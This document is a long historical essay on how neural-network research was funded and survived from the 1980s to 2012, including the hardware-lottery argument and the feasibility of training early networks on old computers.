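John Hopfield came to neural networks from physics. Caltech Magazine's *The Roots of Neural Networks* reports that he left Princeton for Caltech in 1980, partly for its computers, and hoped that networks would show how the brain works. In the network he published in 1982, every unit connects to the others, and the connection from unit i to unit j has the same weight wᵢⱼ in both directions. Written with unit states sᵢ of +1 or −1, the network has an "energy":

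E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

The units update one at a time, each taking the sign of the weighted sum of the others. When a unit changes, E falls, because its sign now matches the sum's. The network has finitely many states, so E cannot fall forever and the network settles. The weights are chosen to make stored patterns low points of E, so a network that starts from a damaged pattern will usually settle into the complete one.

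Physicists knew this kind of mathematics from studying magnets, and Olazaran considers their arrival an important part of the revival. Hopfield's paper, which described the most influential neural network of the early 1980s, acknowledges a grant from the National Science Foundation's materials research division, whose purpose was not to fund neural-network research.

### The System Development Foundation

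The System Development Foundation is a much better example for the funding argument. According to Slashdot's *The Believers*, a summary of an article in the Chronicle of Higher Education, a stranger who had read Hinton's papers called him in the 1980s. The man wanted to fund long-range speculative research, particularly work that "either won't work or, if it does work, won't work for a long time."

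The foundation's money came from the sale of the System Development Corporation, according to Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records*. The corporation began as a non-profit company writing software for the US Air Force, which for years gave it contracts without open bidding. When it became a commercial business in 1969, it had to return some of the benefit to the public. The old non-profit body became a foundation that owned most of the new company's shares and had to spend the proceeds from selling them on research. Three attempts to sell shares to the public failed. The first was due the day after President Nixon announced that the bombing of Hanoi would resume, and the stock market fell. The foundation finally sold the company to the Burroughs Corporation in December 1980.

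The foundation's staff then had a lot of money, no existing clients and a plan to close within a few years. Charles Smith, the director of programmes, organised seminars to find out who was already funding what, because the trustees wanted to complement other funders instead of competing with them. They chose eight areas, including neuroscience and computers that do not execute instructions one at a time. They also looked for important projects that seemed unlikely to get money elsewhere. If a proposal had a chance elsewhere, Smith sometimes helped the researcher rewrite it for the National Science Foundation or the Department of Defense.

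The foundation still sought expert opinion, sending proposals to outside reviewers in confidence. From the end of 1982, the trustees relied mainly on the reviewers' recommendations because the material was too technical for the trustees to judge. Smith picked reviewers who knew the particular field, so a proposal on neural networks did not have to please researchers at the symbolic AI laboratories.

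Neural networks were only a small part of what the System Development Foundation supported. Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records, 1957-1993* (1993) lists papers from a grant to David Zipser, a member of the San Diego group, and reference files on Hopfield and Amari. By far the longest set of grant files concerns Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information, where much of the work used logic and linguistics. Other grants went to computer music, robot hands and Donald Knuth's typefaces. The number of folders is a poor measure of how much money each project received, but the range of projects shows how widely a funder had to spend to have Hinton among its grantees.

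The foundation had committed half its resources by 1984 and stopped encouraging new proposals. By the time it closed in June 1988, neural-network research no longer needed its support. The foundation left about $7 million with the RAND Corporation to look after unfinished projects.

### DARPA joins the revival

DARPA largely dropped neural networks after *Perceptrons* and came back to them when many others were doing the same. In 1985, 60 people attended a meeting on neural networks in Santa Barbara. The first big international conference, in San Diego in June 1987, drew 1,500. Olazaran cites an estimate that the number of researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. DARPA began a study of the field, directed by Bernard Widrow, in October 1987 and finished it the following February.

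The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, although Widrow had wanted to ask for five times as much. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored the study, said the technology was "more important than the atom bomb." DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months. Its deputy director of research called even this a gamble, because nobody had a theory showing that the success of small networks on small problems would carry over to large networks on large problems. The programme aimed in part to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other established methods on tasks such as continuous speech recognition.

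This was a reasonable way to spend money on an uncertain technology, and DARPA's approval made the field more respectable. But it is not evidence for the premise about survival. In a 1990 survey of 700 neural-network researchers, three quarters had entered the field since 1984.

### Why support vector machines looked better

The enthusiasm faded in the 1990s, when many researchers moved to methods with a firmer mathematical basis. The best known, support vector machines, came from the department at Bell Laboratories where LeCun worked. Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik introduced the modern version there in 1992, and Corinna Cortes and Vapnik extended it in 1995.

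A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the widest possible gap. Each example is a list of numbers xᵢ with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. If a boundary can separate the classes, training finds the weights w and constant b that

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example

The width of the gap is 2/‖w‖, so small weights mean a wide gap. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum, and two people with the same data and settings get the same answer. A neural network has many local minima, and its result depends on the random starting weights, the number of layers and the size of each training step. In the 1990s researchers often had to find good settings by trial and error.

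A straight boundary, like a single neuron, cannot represent exclusive-or, so support vector machines add a "kernel". Training uses the examples only through products of pairs, x·z, and a function such as (1 + x·z)² can replace this product. This has the same effect as adding the squares and products of the inputs to each example. With x₁x₂ as an additional input, the machine can represent exclusive-or without a hidden layer to train, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 is above zero only when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

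Vapnik's theory also related the expected error on new examples to the width of the gap instead of the number of inputs. That was attractive when many data sets had only hundreds or thousands of examples. The main disadvantage is that a kernel method compares every example with every other. With 60,000 examples, the full table of comparisons has 3.6 billion entries, so the method needs a lot of computation and memory when data are plentiful.

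Neural networks were still competitive on some tasks. In a 1998 paper by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, their best-known network misread 0.95% of handwritten test digits, while a support vector machine misread 1.1%. When they added distorted copies of the training images, both types of method reached 0.8%. The network's layout was designed for images, whereas an ordinary support vector machine would have done equally well with the pixels in any order. Someone choosing a general-purpose method in 1998 could therefore have preferred the support vector machine for good reasons other than fashion.

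The evidence that neural-network researchers had papers rejected and lost students is weaker than the legend suggests. The evidence for rejected papers is a remark by conference organisers in 2000, as recalled by Simard and colleagues. The remark concerned only words in titles, and Simard and colleagues worked on neural networks themselves. On students, Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, that grants for AI became harder to get after the 1980s boom and that this reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdocs, but he is describing AI as a whole. He also recalls that in 1994 two of the seven members of Manchester University's AI group worked on neural networks, and that the group's professor counted neural networks among the field's three or so "islands of success". Neural networks seem to have been respected in the mid-1990s and poorly regarded by the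 end of the decade.

### Bell Labs, Lugano and Toronto

Bell Labs supported neural networks because it wanted machines that could read. Work on handwritten digits began there in the mid-1980s, using data from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate ZIP code reading. The laboratory also developed special chips for neural networks. In 1996, after successful field trials, NCR's cheque-reading machines began using the laboratory's technology. AT&T, which owned both Bell Labs and NCR, split up that same year, and the researchers ended up in a different company from the cheque readers. So the company's support lasted as long as its commercial plans did, and even a successful product didn't protect the research for long.

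Jürgen Schmidhuber's group worked at IDSIA, a small institute in Lugano that the Italian businessman Angelo Dalle Molle had founded in 1988. In 1997 Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter described long short-term memory, a network for sequences such as speech. In ordinary networks of this kind, the error signal usually shrinks at every step back in time until it is too weak to learn from. Their network contains cells that carry a value forward largely unchanged, so the error signal can travel back over many steps. The paper acknowledges a grant from the German national research foundation. These were ordinary European sources of academic funding, outside the American quarrel between connectionists and symbolic researchers.

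Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987. He says on CIFAR's website that he moved partly because of a fellowship from the institute. Communications of the ACM also attributes the move partly to his opposition to the role of American computer scientists in Reagan's missile defence programme. The fellowship came from a programme on AI and robotics that CIFAR had started in 1983. According to CIFAR's *40 years*, its researchers contributed to computer vision and to knowledge representation, a mainly symbolic subject. CIFAR was backing a promising scientist within a broad programme and had not yet bet on neural networks. From 1998 to 2001 Hinton was in London, running a computational neuroscience unit that a private charity had endowed.

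CIFAR took a risk on neural networks in 2004 when it funded Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, a programme Hinton had proposed. According to CIFAR's *Our story*, he had brought the idea to the institute in the early 2000s. Sandusky names Yoshua Bengio and David Fleet among his collaborators on the proposal, and LeCun was also a member of the programme. CIFAR renewed it in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, so it had four years before its first renewal and five or six between later ones.

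CIFAR's programme cost about one million Canadian dollars a year according to *AI in Canada*, an unsigned history on the web, so the figure is rough at best. DARPA's 1989 programme cost about 14 million US dollars a year. Divided among researchers at several universities, CIFAR's money could pay for meetings and some time away from teaching, but hardly for laboratory salaries and equipment, much of which the universities and the Canadian government's research council were already funding. The size of the budget fits CIFAR's description of its contribution as "connective tissue" better than the claim that it kept the field alive.

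### The dispute over credit

Any list of survivors depends on whose work one thinks led to modern AI, and Schmidhuber has argued for years that the usual list is wrong. In 2015 he published a critique of a *Nature* review article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, accusing them of citing one another and leaving out earlier inventors. He says that Ivakhnenko had the first working deep networks, Linnainmaa published modern backpropagation first, Fukushima designed the first convolutional network, and Amari described the memory usually named after Hopfield ten years before Hopfield did. He also complains that his own group has been denied credit, so he has a stake in the dispute.

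Many of the dates support him. Liu even finds a version of the Hopfield network in Rosenblatt's work of 1960. Hinton answered in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said Rumelhart had found it independently, long after people in other fields, and the group had failed to cite them because it did not know the history. Hinton does claim to have shown clearly that the method can learn useful internal representations, which made it popular. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *"Experienced" history of Neural Networks* argues that much of the recent innovation lies in implementation on faster machines with more data, which makes it "very tricky" to name a father of the field.

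Both sides can be right, because being first and being influential are different achievements. Schmidhuber's version is more awkward for the funding argument. If the important step was the invention, much of it took place in Kyiv, Helsinki and Tokyo, and the System Development Foundation and CIFAR had no part in that work. The people these two funders supported matter much more if the important step was persuading other researchers. But in that case the money paid for demonstrations and a community, and the ideas might have been developed without it.

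### Which survivors the argument needs

| Kind of support | Who had it | What the payer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate bet against the consensus | The San Diego group, from the System Development Foundation; Hinton's programme of 2004, from CIFAR | Long-range work that other funders were unlikely to support |
| Shelter in another discipline | Rumelhart and McClelland in psychology, Hopfield in physics, Grossberg in mathematics, Willshaw and von der Malsburg in neuroscience | Models of the mind and brain, or good mathematics |
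| A country or company with different priorities | Ivakhnenko, Amari, Kohonen, Fukushima, Bell Labs, Schmidhuber's group | National science, or machines that read |

Some of these placements are debatable, since Hinton had all three kinds of support at different times and ONR's funding for the San Diego group was partly a bet. Werbos does not belong in the table because nobody supported him for a crucial period.

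The argument concludes that funders should deliberately bet on unfashionable research, so it depends on examples of such bets. These are the smallest group, and they came late. The System Development Foundation started its programme in 1981, after psychologists had already brought Hinton to San Diego. CIFAR's programme began after banks had been using neural networks for years. Neural-network research survived most of the 1970s, when the field was at its weakest, without funding from either organisation.

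A defender of the premise could answer that survival is too low a standard. A few people writing papers about nerve cells might have kept the idea alive for decades without turning it into a technology, and the deliberate bets helped the researchers who did. That is plausible for the 1986 paper and the Canadian programme, but the argument then depends on the third premise, that this help made success come sooner.

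It is easier to defend the weaker premise that neural networks survived because the leaders of AI did not control all the money. Psychologists, physicists, foreign academies and a telephone company had their own budgets and their own reasons for spending them. This supports keeping funders independent of each other and letting neighbouring disciplines work on the same problems. A single funder that reserves a tenth of its budget for unpopular ideas does not reproduce those conditions, because the same people still decide which unpopular ideas deserve the money.

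## The hardware lottery: could neural networks have succeeded earlier?

The third premise of the funding argument, that support for neural networks brought their success forward, depends partly on the computers of the time. If no affordable machine could train a useful network before a certain year, no grant could have produced a success before then. Hooker (2020) gives the best-known version of this objection in *The Hardware Lottery*, arguing that an idea can win just because it suits the available hardware and software.

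### Ideas and the machines they need

Hooker starts by observing that a new idea in computing needs many things at once and fails if any one of them is missing. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered his main ideas a century later, when they had vacuum tubes. Anyone judging the design by its results when Babbage died in 1871 would have called it a failure.

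For most of the history of AI, researchers had to use general-purpose processors. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, so a company that designed a specialized chip could expect general-purpose ones to soon overtake it. A new chip also costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop. Researchers therefore took the hardware as given and looked for ideas that ran well on it.

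An ordinary processor gets its data from memory through a single channel, known as the "von Neumann bottleneck", and handles instructions more or less one after another. This design works well for programs full of decisions and exceptions, but less well for neural networks. Computing a layer's output for one example means multiplying a matrix (the table of weights) by a list of inputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, and the processor must fetch every one of them to do a single multiplication and addition with each.

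The thousand sums don't depend on each other, so a machine with a thousand small arithmetic units could compute them all at the same time. It could also process 100 examples together, fetching each weight once and using it 100 times. Graphics processors (GPUs) work roughly this way, because a video game has to repeat the same simple calculation for every point on the screen. In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs. Hooker calls this a fluke, since the chips' designers had a different use in mind and gamers had paid for the development.

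Her most striking example compares two projects. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, Hooker reports, another group solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware, because the later group already knew that the task was solvable and had worked out a clever way to divide it among the GPUs. The example also contradicts Hooker's claim that on ordinary processors "it simply wasn't possible to train deep neural networks with multiple layers." Training large networks on them was slow and expensive, but Google did it in 2012, and Bell Labs had earlier trained small ones for its cheque readers.

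Hooker also overstates how long the field waited for hardware. She counts four decades from the first paper on backpropagation to its useful application on GPUs, and dates its invention and reinventions to 1963, 1976 and 1988, using the years of the editions she cites. Linnainmaa originally described the calculation in 1970, and the *Nature* paper that made it famous appeared in 1986. Between those dates most neural-network researchers didn't know the method, so faster machines would not have helped them much.

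### Programming languages and capsule networks

Software can have the same effect as hardware. Until the mid-1990s, students of AI were expected to master LISP or Prolog, which suited logical expressions but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker says that connectionists had no obviously suitable language until Matlab in 1992, and that good software for their work became common only in the 2000s, with packages such as Torch. In the meantime, most connectionists wrote in lower-level languages like C++. She concludes that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted the existing tools easily.

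Her argument about programming languages is weaker. John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, created LISP for that kind of research, so the popularity of symbolic AI explains the popularity of LISP at least as well as the reverse. Lacking a suitable language is also a much smaller obstacle than lacking suitable hardware, since a competent programmer could write backpropagation in a few pages of Fortran.

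Capsule networks are Hooker's example of a recent idea that may have lost the lottery. Ordinary image networks have trouble recognising rotated objects and represent poorly how parts form a whole. Capsule networks are meant to fix both problems with unusual operations, such as routing by agreement, in which a part passes its information to the larger object it seems to belong to. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that these operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's neural-network chips, because both are built around matrix multiplication.

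This shows only that testing capsule networks at scale costs more than testing a conventional design, not whether they are a good idea, and Hooker doesn't claim otherwise. She acknowledges that "it is hard to model the counterfactual" of whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. For neural networks, though, we can narrow the answer by calculation, because the speeds of old computers are on record.

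### A small network on old computers

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed in the early 1990s, is a good test case. It learned by playing against itself, so it didn't need a dataset that might not have existed earlier. Board games also have clear inputs and a clear measure of success, as Tesauro (1995) points out in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*.

The network looks at a position and predicts the outcome of the game. After turn t, the program changes the weights by

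Δw = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Pₖ, summed over turns k = 1 to t

Here Pₜ is the prediction at turn t, and α sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes ∇Pₖ, the effect of each weight on the prediction at turn k. If the program rates the new position higher than the last one, it shifts the weights in the direction that would have raised its earlier predictions. λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the correction for positions further back.

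In his original paper, Tesauro reported that networks trained this way beat comparable ones trained on a massive set of expert moves. When he added hand-designed features to the input, the networks came close to expert level and did well against world-class players.

Liu estimates that the training took about 2 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations. A rough check gives a similar number. A network with 200 inputs and 80 hidden neurons has about 16,000 weights, so judging one position takes about 32,000 operations. If each turn has 20 legal moves, a game lasts 55 turns and training takes 300,000 games, the total is about 10¹³, not counting the operations needed to update the weights.

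The network from Hinton's laboratory that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 took about 25,000 times as much computation to train as TD-Gammon. Computing its output for one image takes about 1.4 billion operations, and backpropagation roughly triples that. Training used each of 1.2 million images about 90 times, for a total of close to 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The computer scientist Jack Dongarra has timed many computers on a standard task, solving 100 equations with 100 unknowns. *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, his report from the 1980s, covers machines from the Cray supercomputers to the IBM PC, and a later edition, Dongarra (2001), adds the machines of the 1990s. He warns that the results are a poor guide to a computer's overall performance. But the task suits this purpose well because it consists mostly of multiplications and additions on a table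 of 10,000 numbers, nearly as many as TD-Gammon had weights, so the speeds already include the time spent fetching data from memory.

Dividing the computation needed for each of the two training runs by Dongarra's speeds gives the times below. Dongarra gives no prices, so the table uses commonly quoted round figures for a new machine. The actual price could easily have been half or double.

| Machine | Million operations a second | TD-Gammon | 2012 image network | Rough price |
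|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970: DEC PDP-10, common in AI laboratories | 0.04 | 16 years | 400,000 years | Several hundred thousand dollars |
| 1970: CDC 7600 supercomputer | 3.3 | 70 days | 4,800 years | $5 million |
| 1980: DEC VAX-11/780, shared by a department | 0.14 | 4.5 years | 110,000 years | $200,000 |
| 1980: Cray-1S supercomputer | 12 | 19 days | 1,300 years | $8 million |
| About 1990: Cray Y-MP, 8 processors | 275 | 20 hours | 58 years | $20 million |
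| 1992: IBM RS/6000-580 workstation | 38 | 6 days | 420 years | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| 2000: PC with a 1,200 MHz Athlon chip | 558 | 10 hours | 28 years | $2,000 |

These training times are rough, because careful programming could make a machine several times faster, especially on large problems. The Cray Y-MP reached only a tenth of its theoretical maximum speed on Dongarra's small task, but 80% on a task with 1,000 equations, where programmers could also choose their own method. At the higher speed, it could have trained the 2012 network in about seven years instead of 58. So Hooker is right that the fit between a program and a machine matters a great deal, even on the same computer.

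### Two feasibility dates

The feasibility date of an approach, the first year when affordable hardware and data would have let it succeed, depends on the task. Papert claimed that the demonstrations of the 1980s could have run on the computers of 1970, and he was clearly right about the smallest of them. Exclusive-or training took 2,232 rounds. Even if each round covered all four pairs of inputs and each pair took 100 operations, a PDP-10 could have finished in under half a minute.

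The earliest feasible date for TD-Gammon is harder to determine because it depends on who was paying. If a $5 million CDC 7600 ran continuously for five years, each day would cost about $2,700, so one training run in 1970 would have cost about $190,000. On a Cray in 1980 it would have cost about $85,000. New methods rarely work the first time, and ten attempts would have cost ten times as much. ARPA could have afforded ten attempts in either year, but the Office of Naval Research, whose grants were $50,000, could not. An ordinary research group had to wait for the fast workstations of around 1990. Tesauro used one, which Tech Monitor identified as an IBM RS/6000.

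Hardware was therefore probably good enough for small networks by about 1980 for researchers with a rich sponsor, and by about 1990 for those without one. Hardware alone can't explain why nobody built something like TD-Gammon in the 1980s. Researchers in 1980 also lacked its learning rule, which Richard Sutton published in 1988, and most had never heard of backpropagation.

If a laboratory is willing to wait three months for a result, training a network as large as the 2012 one requires about 64 billion operations a second. That is 115 times the speed of the Athlon PC, or almost seven doublings. Between the 1992 workstation and the Athlon, speed doubled about every two years. PCs improved faster. An early IBM PC with an arithmetic chip ran 12,000 operations a second, which implies a doubling about every 15 months until 2000. If ordinary computers had kept improving at a rate between these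 two, they would have reached the required speed between 2008 and 2014.

GPUs made large neural networks feasible sooner, though probably only by a few years. Two GPUs trained the 2012 network in about a week, so cards some 15 times slower, which were on sale by about 2007, could have trained it in three months. But the network also needed more than a million labelled photographs, and the ImageNet collection appeared only in 2009. The NEC SX-5, a 16-processor supercomputer in Dongarra's 2001 edition, could have done the arithmetic in about four months, but its owner would not have had the photographs. Large networks therefore became feasible in about 2009, and in the last couple of years before that the main obstacle was probably data, which a funder could have paid for.

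The gap between the two dates is a problem for both sides. Supporters of the funding argument can say that small networks could have succeeded up to a decade earlier, and that more money for research on training them might have brought this about. But TD-Gammon's success in the early 1990s did not prevent the second period of neglect, which began a few years later, and an earlier success at backgammon might have made just as little difference. The results that finally convinced researchers came from large networks, which no research grant in 1985 could have paid for.

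### The lottery on present chips

GPUs happened to suit neural networks, but since the mid-2010s chip designers have built hardware specifically for them. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, written at Google DeepMind, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) worries that designers now focus too much on the Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. He thinks the hardware lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on what works on existing machines, as it did with deep learning on GPUs, but can also hold back ideas that don't suit those machines. His example is text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it from left to right. It might prove better in the long run, but it lacks efficient hardware.

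According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a design that trains efficiently attracts more tests, better software and more investment, which reinforce its advantage until its dominance seems inevitable. The paper adds that this doesn't prove that the alternatives are better.

Two other recent papers have more direct evidence. *Beyond Speedups* (2026) studies evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them. GPUs speed up some of these algorithms far more than others, because some can process many candidates in one batch while others must often stop to coordinate. The algorithm that does best in a given number of trials may therefore not do best in a given amount of time. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) reports a search through 1,942 designs for language models that run on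 users' own devices. The best design, including the share of the model that should be active at any one time, depends on which hardware limit is tightest.

These results support the claim that hardware affects which method looks best. Researchers whose method loses can always blame the hardware, and some now present their methods as suited to future chips. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, proposes a network whose units interact only with their neighbours, and suggests that it would suit a kind of "causal hardware" that may exist one day, though the network also trains well on present GPUs. The results also suggest a way to test such explanations. A method that has lost the hardware lottery should do well when researchers count operations or examples instead of hours. If it loses by every measure, hardware is probably not the reason.

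The word "lottery" can also mislead, because neural networks owe part of their success to the method itself and not only to luck with hardware. A support vector machine trained on 1.2 million images would need to compare more than a trillion pairs of examples if it used the full table of comparisons, and no plausible chip would make that easy. The computation needed to train a neural network grows more slowly as data accumulate.

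### Fund the idea, fund the machine, or wait

People who accept the hardware lottery can still disagree about what a funder should do. One option is to pay for research on an idea before the machines it needs are ready. This makes most sense when the field still lacks a key insight, as neural network research did in the 1970s. It makes less sense once the idea is in print and only needs faster machines. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from machine translation. In 1997 two researchers proposed a network with one part that reads a sentence and another that writes its translation. Publication preserved the idea, but it attracted little interest until 2013, when others revived it with the help of GPUs. Within about two years neural systems were winning the field's annual contests, and in 2016 Google Translate switched to them.

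Hooker prefers a second option, sustained public and private funding for chips that have no immediate market. She mentions a $1.5 billion DARPA programme and a $47 billion Chinese fund, but says even this may be far too little because hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) makes a similar case for designing algorithms and chips together, down to the physics of the circuits, instead of leaving the match to chance.

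The history of neural networks is not encouraging for this option. Several groups built special machines for them in the 1980s and 1990s, but Hooker herself reports that the promising ones were short-lived, because custom chips cost too much and had no consumer market. Ordinary processors were also improving quickly. If they double in speed every two years, a special chip that starts with a tenfold advantage loses it in less than seven years, two or three of which are spent developing the chip. This objection is weaker now that ordinary processors improve more slowly, but the funder still has to guess right about both the idea and the chip.

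The cheapest option for researchers with little computing power is to wait for the gap to shrink. Saphra and colleagues write that commercial translation systems with enormous computing power dominated the rankings for years, until an academic group with modest hardware and more efficient software clearly won at translation into English in 2013. They expect today's gaps to shrink similarly. They also say that large language models for translation arrived in the 2000s only when researchers noticed that they had ignored the growth in computing power for too long.

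Waiting for better hardware works only if somebody notices when it arrives and still knows what to do with it. The feasibility date is the earliest an approach could have succeeded, and success can come much later. If large networks became feasible in about 2009, no amount of money could have produced the ImageNet result in 1995. But without people who had kept working on neural networks, the same result might have come in 2015 or 2020 instead of 2012. CIFAR's programme began in 2004, before the feasibility date, so it could have sped up the success of large networks only by shortening the delay after 2009.

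## The comeback of 2006 to 2012 and what the surviving groups added

Large neural networks became feasible around 2009, and in 2012 the performance of one convinced computer vision researchers that the approach worked. The third premise of the funding argument is that support made this success come sooner. Whether it did depends on what would have happened without the groups that had kept working on neural networks. Those groups produced most, but not all, of the results that led up to 2012.

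### Training one layer at a time

Backpropagation had trouble training networks with many layers because the error signal usually shrinks as it passes back through each one. If every layer cuts the signal to a quarter, about 1/4,000 of it is left after six layers, and the earliest weights hardly change. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Hinton, Osindero and Teh avoided this problem by first training each layer separately, mostly without labels.

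Each layer starts as a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has input units, hidden units and no connections within either group. The program shows it an image, switches hidden units on at random with probabilities that depend on the image, and then uses the hidden units to reconstruct the image. It changes the weight between input i and hidden unit j by

Δwᵢⱼ = η (⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

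Here η is the step size, x and h are the states of the input and hidden units, and the angle brackets denote averages. The weight grows if the two units are on together more often for real images than for reconstructions, so the hidden units come to represent patterns that are common in real images. The program then freezes the layer and uses its hidden units as the input to the next one. Only the top layer receives the labels, and a final stage adjusts all the layers together. Hinton and colleagues proved that adding a layer cannot lower a bound on the probability that the network assigns to its training data, but the proof assumes a slower learning rule than the one they used.

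They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, without giving the network any information about which pixels were next to each other. It misread 1.25% of the test digits, against 1.4% for the best support vector machine and 1.51% for an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. The lead over the support vector machine was only 15 digits out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. Three years earlier, Simard and colleagues had already reached 0.4% with a network that used the layout of the image and was trained on distorted versions of the digits.

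The 2006 work by Hinton's group, one of those that had survived, mainly made deep networks look trainable again. CIFAR's programme was two years old at the time. In his 2014 survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, Schmidhuber dates the expression "deep learning" to around 2006 and says that a digit-recognition result from Hinton's group helped to arouse interest. He is usually reluctant to credit Hinton, which makes this more believable.

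### Graphics processors

Schmidhuber's survey lists two early attempts to run neural networks on GPUs. The reported speedup was twentyfold in the first, in 2004, and up to fourfold in the second, in 2006, which used a convolutional network, the kind designed for images. Until 2007, programmers had to rewrite the whole algorithm as a series of graphics operations. Then the GPU maker Nvidia released CUDA, which let them program GPUs in a language similar to C.

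Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to speed up Hinton's layer-by-layer method. On a network with 45 million weights, a GPU processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while a dual-core processor took more than a day. For a four-layer network with 100 million weights, training time fell from several weeks to about a day. By comparison, Hinton's 2006 digit network had 1.6 million weights. The paper did not test whether the bigger networks were more accurate than rival methods. Andrew Ng's group at Stanford had not been among those that kept neural networks going, but the algorithm it sped up came from Hinton's group, which had.

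Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, one of the surviving groups, asked whether the complicated new methods were needed. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers and 12 million weights by plain backpropagation, without pretraining or any special layout for images. They distorted the training digits differently in every round, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. It misread 0.35% of the test digits, beating the previous record of 0.39%, set by a group that included LeCun. Training took almost five days on a GPU and would have taken roughly six months on an ordinary processor, which was about 40 times slower.

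Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. This supports the hardware explanation of the comeback, especially since they had reason to stress their own ideas. Their acknowledgements also fit poorly with the story of bold funders, because the money came from a company and from a Swiss innovation agency that was funding a project on filling in forms.

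The Lugano group then moved to convolutional networks, again on GPUs. In a 2011 contest on recognising German traffic signs, they averaged the outputs of several networks and misidentified 0.56% of the signs. The error rate was about twice as high for people, three times as high for the closest neural competitor (from LeCun's group), and six times as high for the best method without neural networks. In Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, similar networks misread 6.5% of handwritten Chinese characters, against 10% for the best earlier method. That task had 3,755 classes, and training on an ordinary processor would have taken more than a year.

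Many computer vision researchers were unconvinced. Jitendra Malik, a prominent sceptic at Berkeley, recalls in Communications of the ACM that his colleagues regarded MNIST as a toy dataset. He told Hinton that convincing them would require results on the real-world images they used.

### Speech recognition

The usual method for speech recognition was the hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how one sound follows another. It had never completely displaced neural networks, and many systems in the early 2000s combined the two. Schmidhuber reports that his group's long short-term memory networks roughly matched systems based on hidden Markov models at recognizing spoken digits in 2003 and outperformed them at spotting keywords in 2007.

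Large companies took notice after a summer project that Hinton started at Microsoft in 2009. According to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM, Hinton and two graduate students needed only months to match a system that the company had worked on for more than a decade. Another of Hinton's students took the approach to Google, which soon used it in Android phones. The Microsoft project only matched the older system, but how quickly it did so is remarkable and shows what experienced researchers from the surviving groups could do once they had a big company's data and computers.

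### ImageNet and the network of 2012

ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, came from outside the surviving groups. Fei-Fei Li's computer vision group collected over 15 million images from the web and paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them in roughly 22,000 categories. Earlier labelled collections usually had tens of thousands of images. From 2010 an annual contest used 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Programs could make five guesses per test image, and the error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

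The winner of the 2010 ImageNet competition had an error rate of 28.2%. By 2012 the best entry that relied on hand-designed features still had an error rate of 26.2%, while the network in Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached 15.3%. The network made about 1,090 fewer errors per 10,000 images than that entry. When the Lugano group took the MNIST record in 2010, its margin was four errors per 10,000 images.

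The Toronto network had eight layers of trainable weights, with 60 million weights in all. A single network scored 18.2%. The winning figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection. The design of convolutional networks was more than 20 years old, but two of the other ingredients were recent:

- In the older kind of neuron, the output levels off for large inputs, which makes the error signal tiny. The Toronto group used neurons that output the weighted sum itself if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In a test on a smaller network, these reached the same training error six times faster.
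- Dropout switches off each neuron in certain layers with probability one half every time the network sees an example. Neurons then can't rely on particular other neurons, and the network is less likely to memorise its training images.

Both came out of Hinton's laboratory. A 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton introduced the new neurons as a way to improve restricted Boltzmann machines. The 2012 network therefore used a by-product of the research on unsupervised pretraining, though not the pretraining itself. If a funder had asked in 2008 which part of Hinton's programme would lead to success, the answer would probably have been pretraining.

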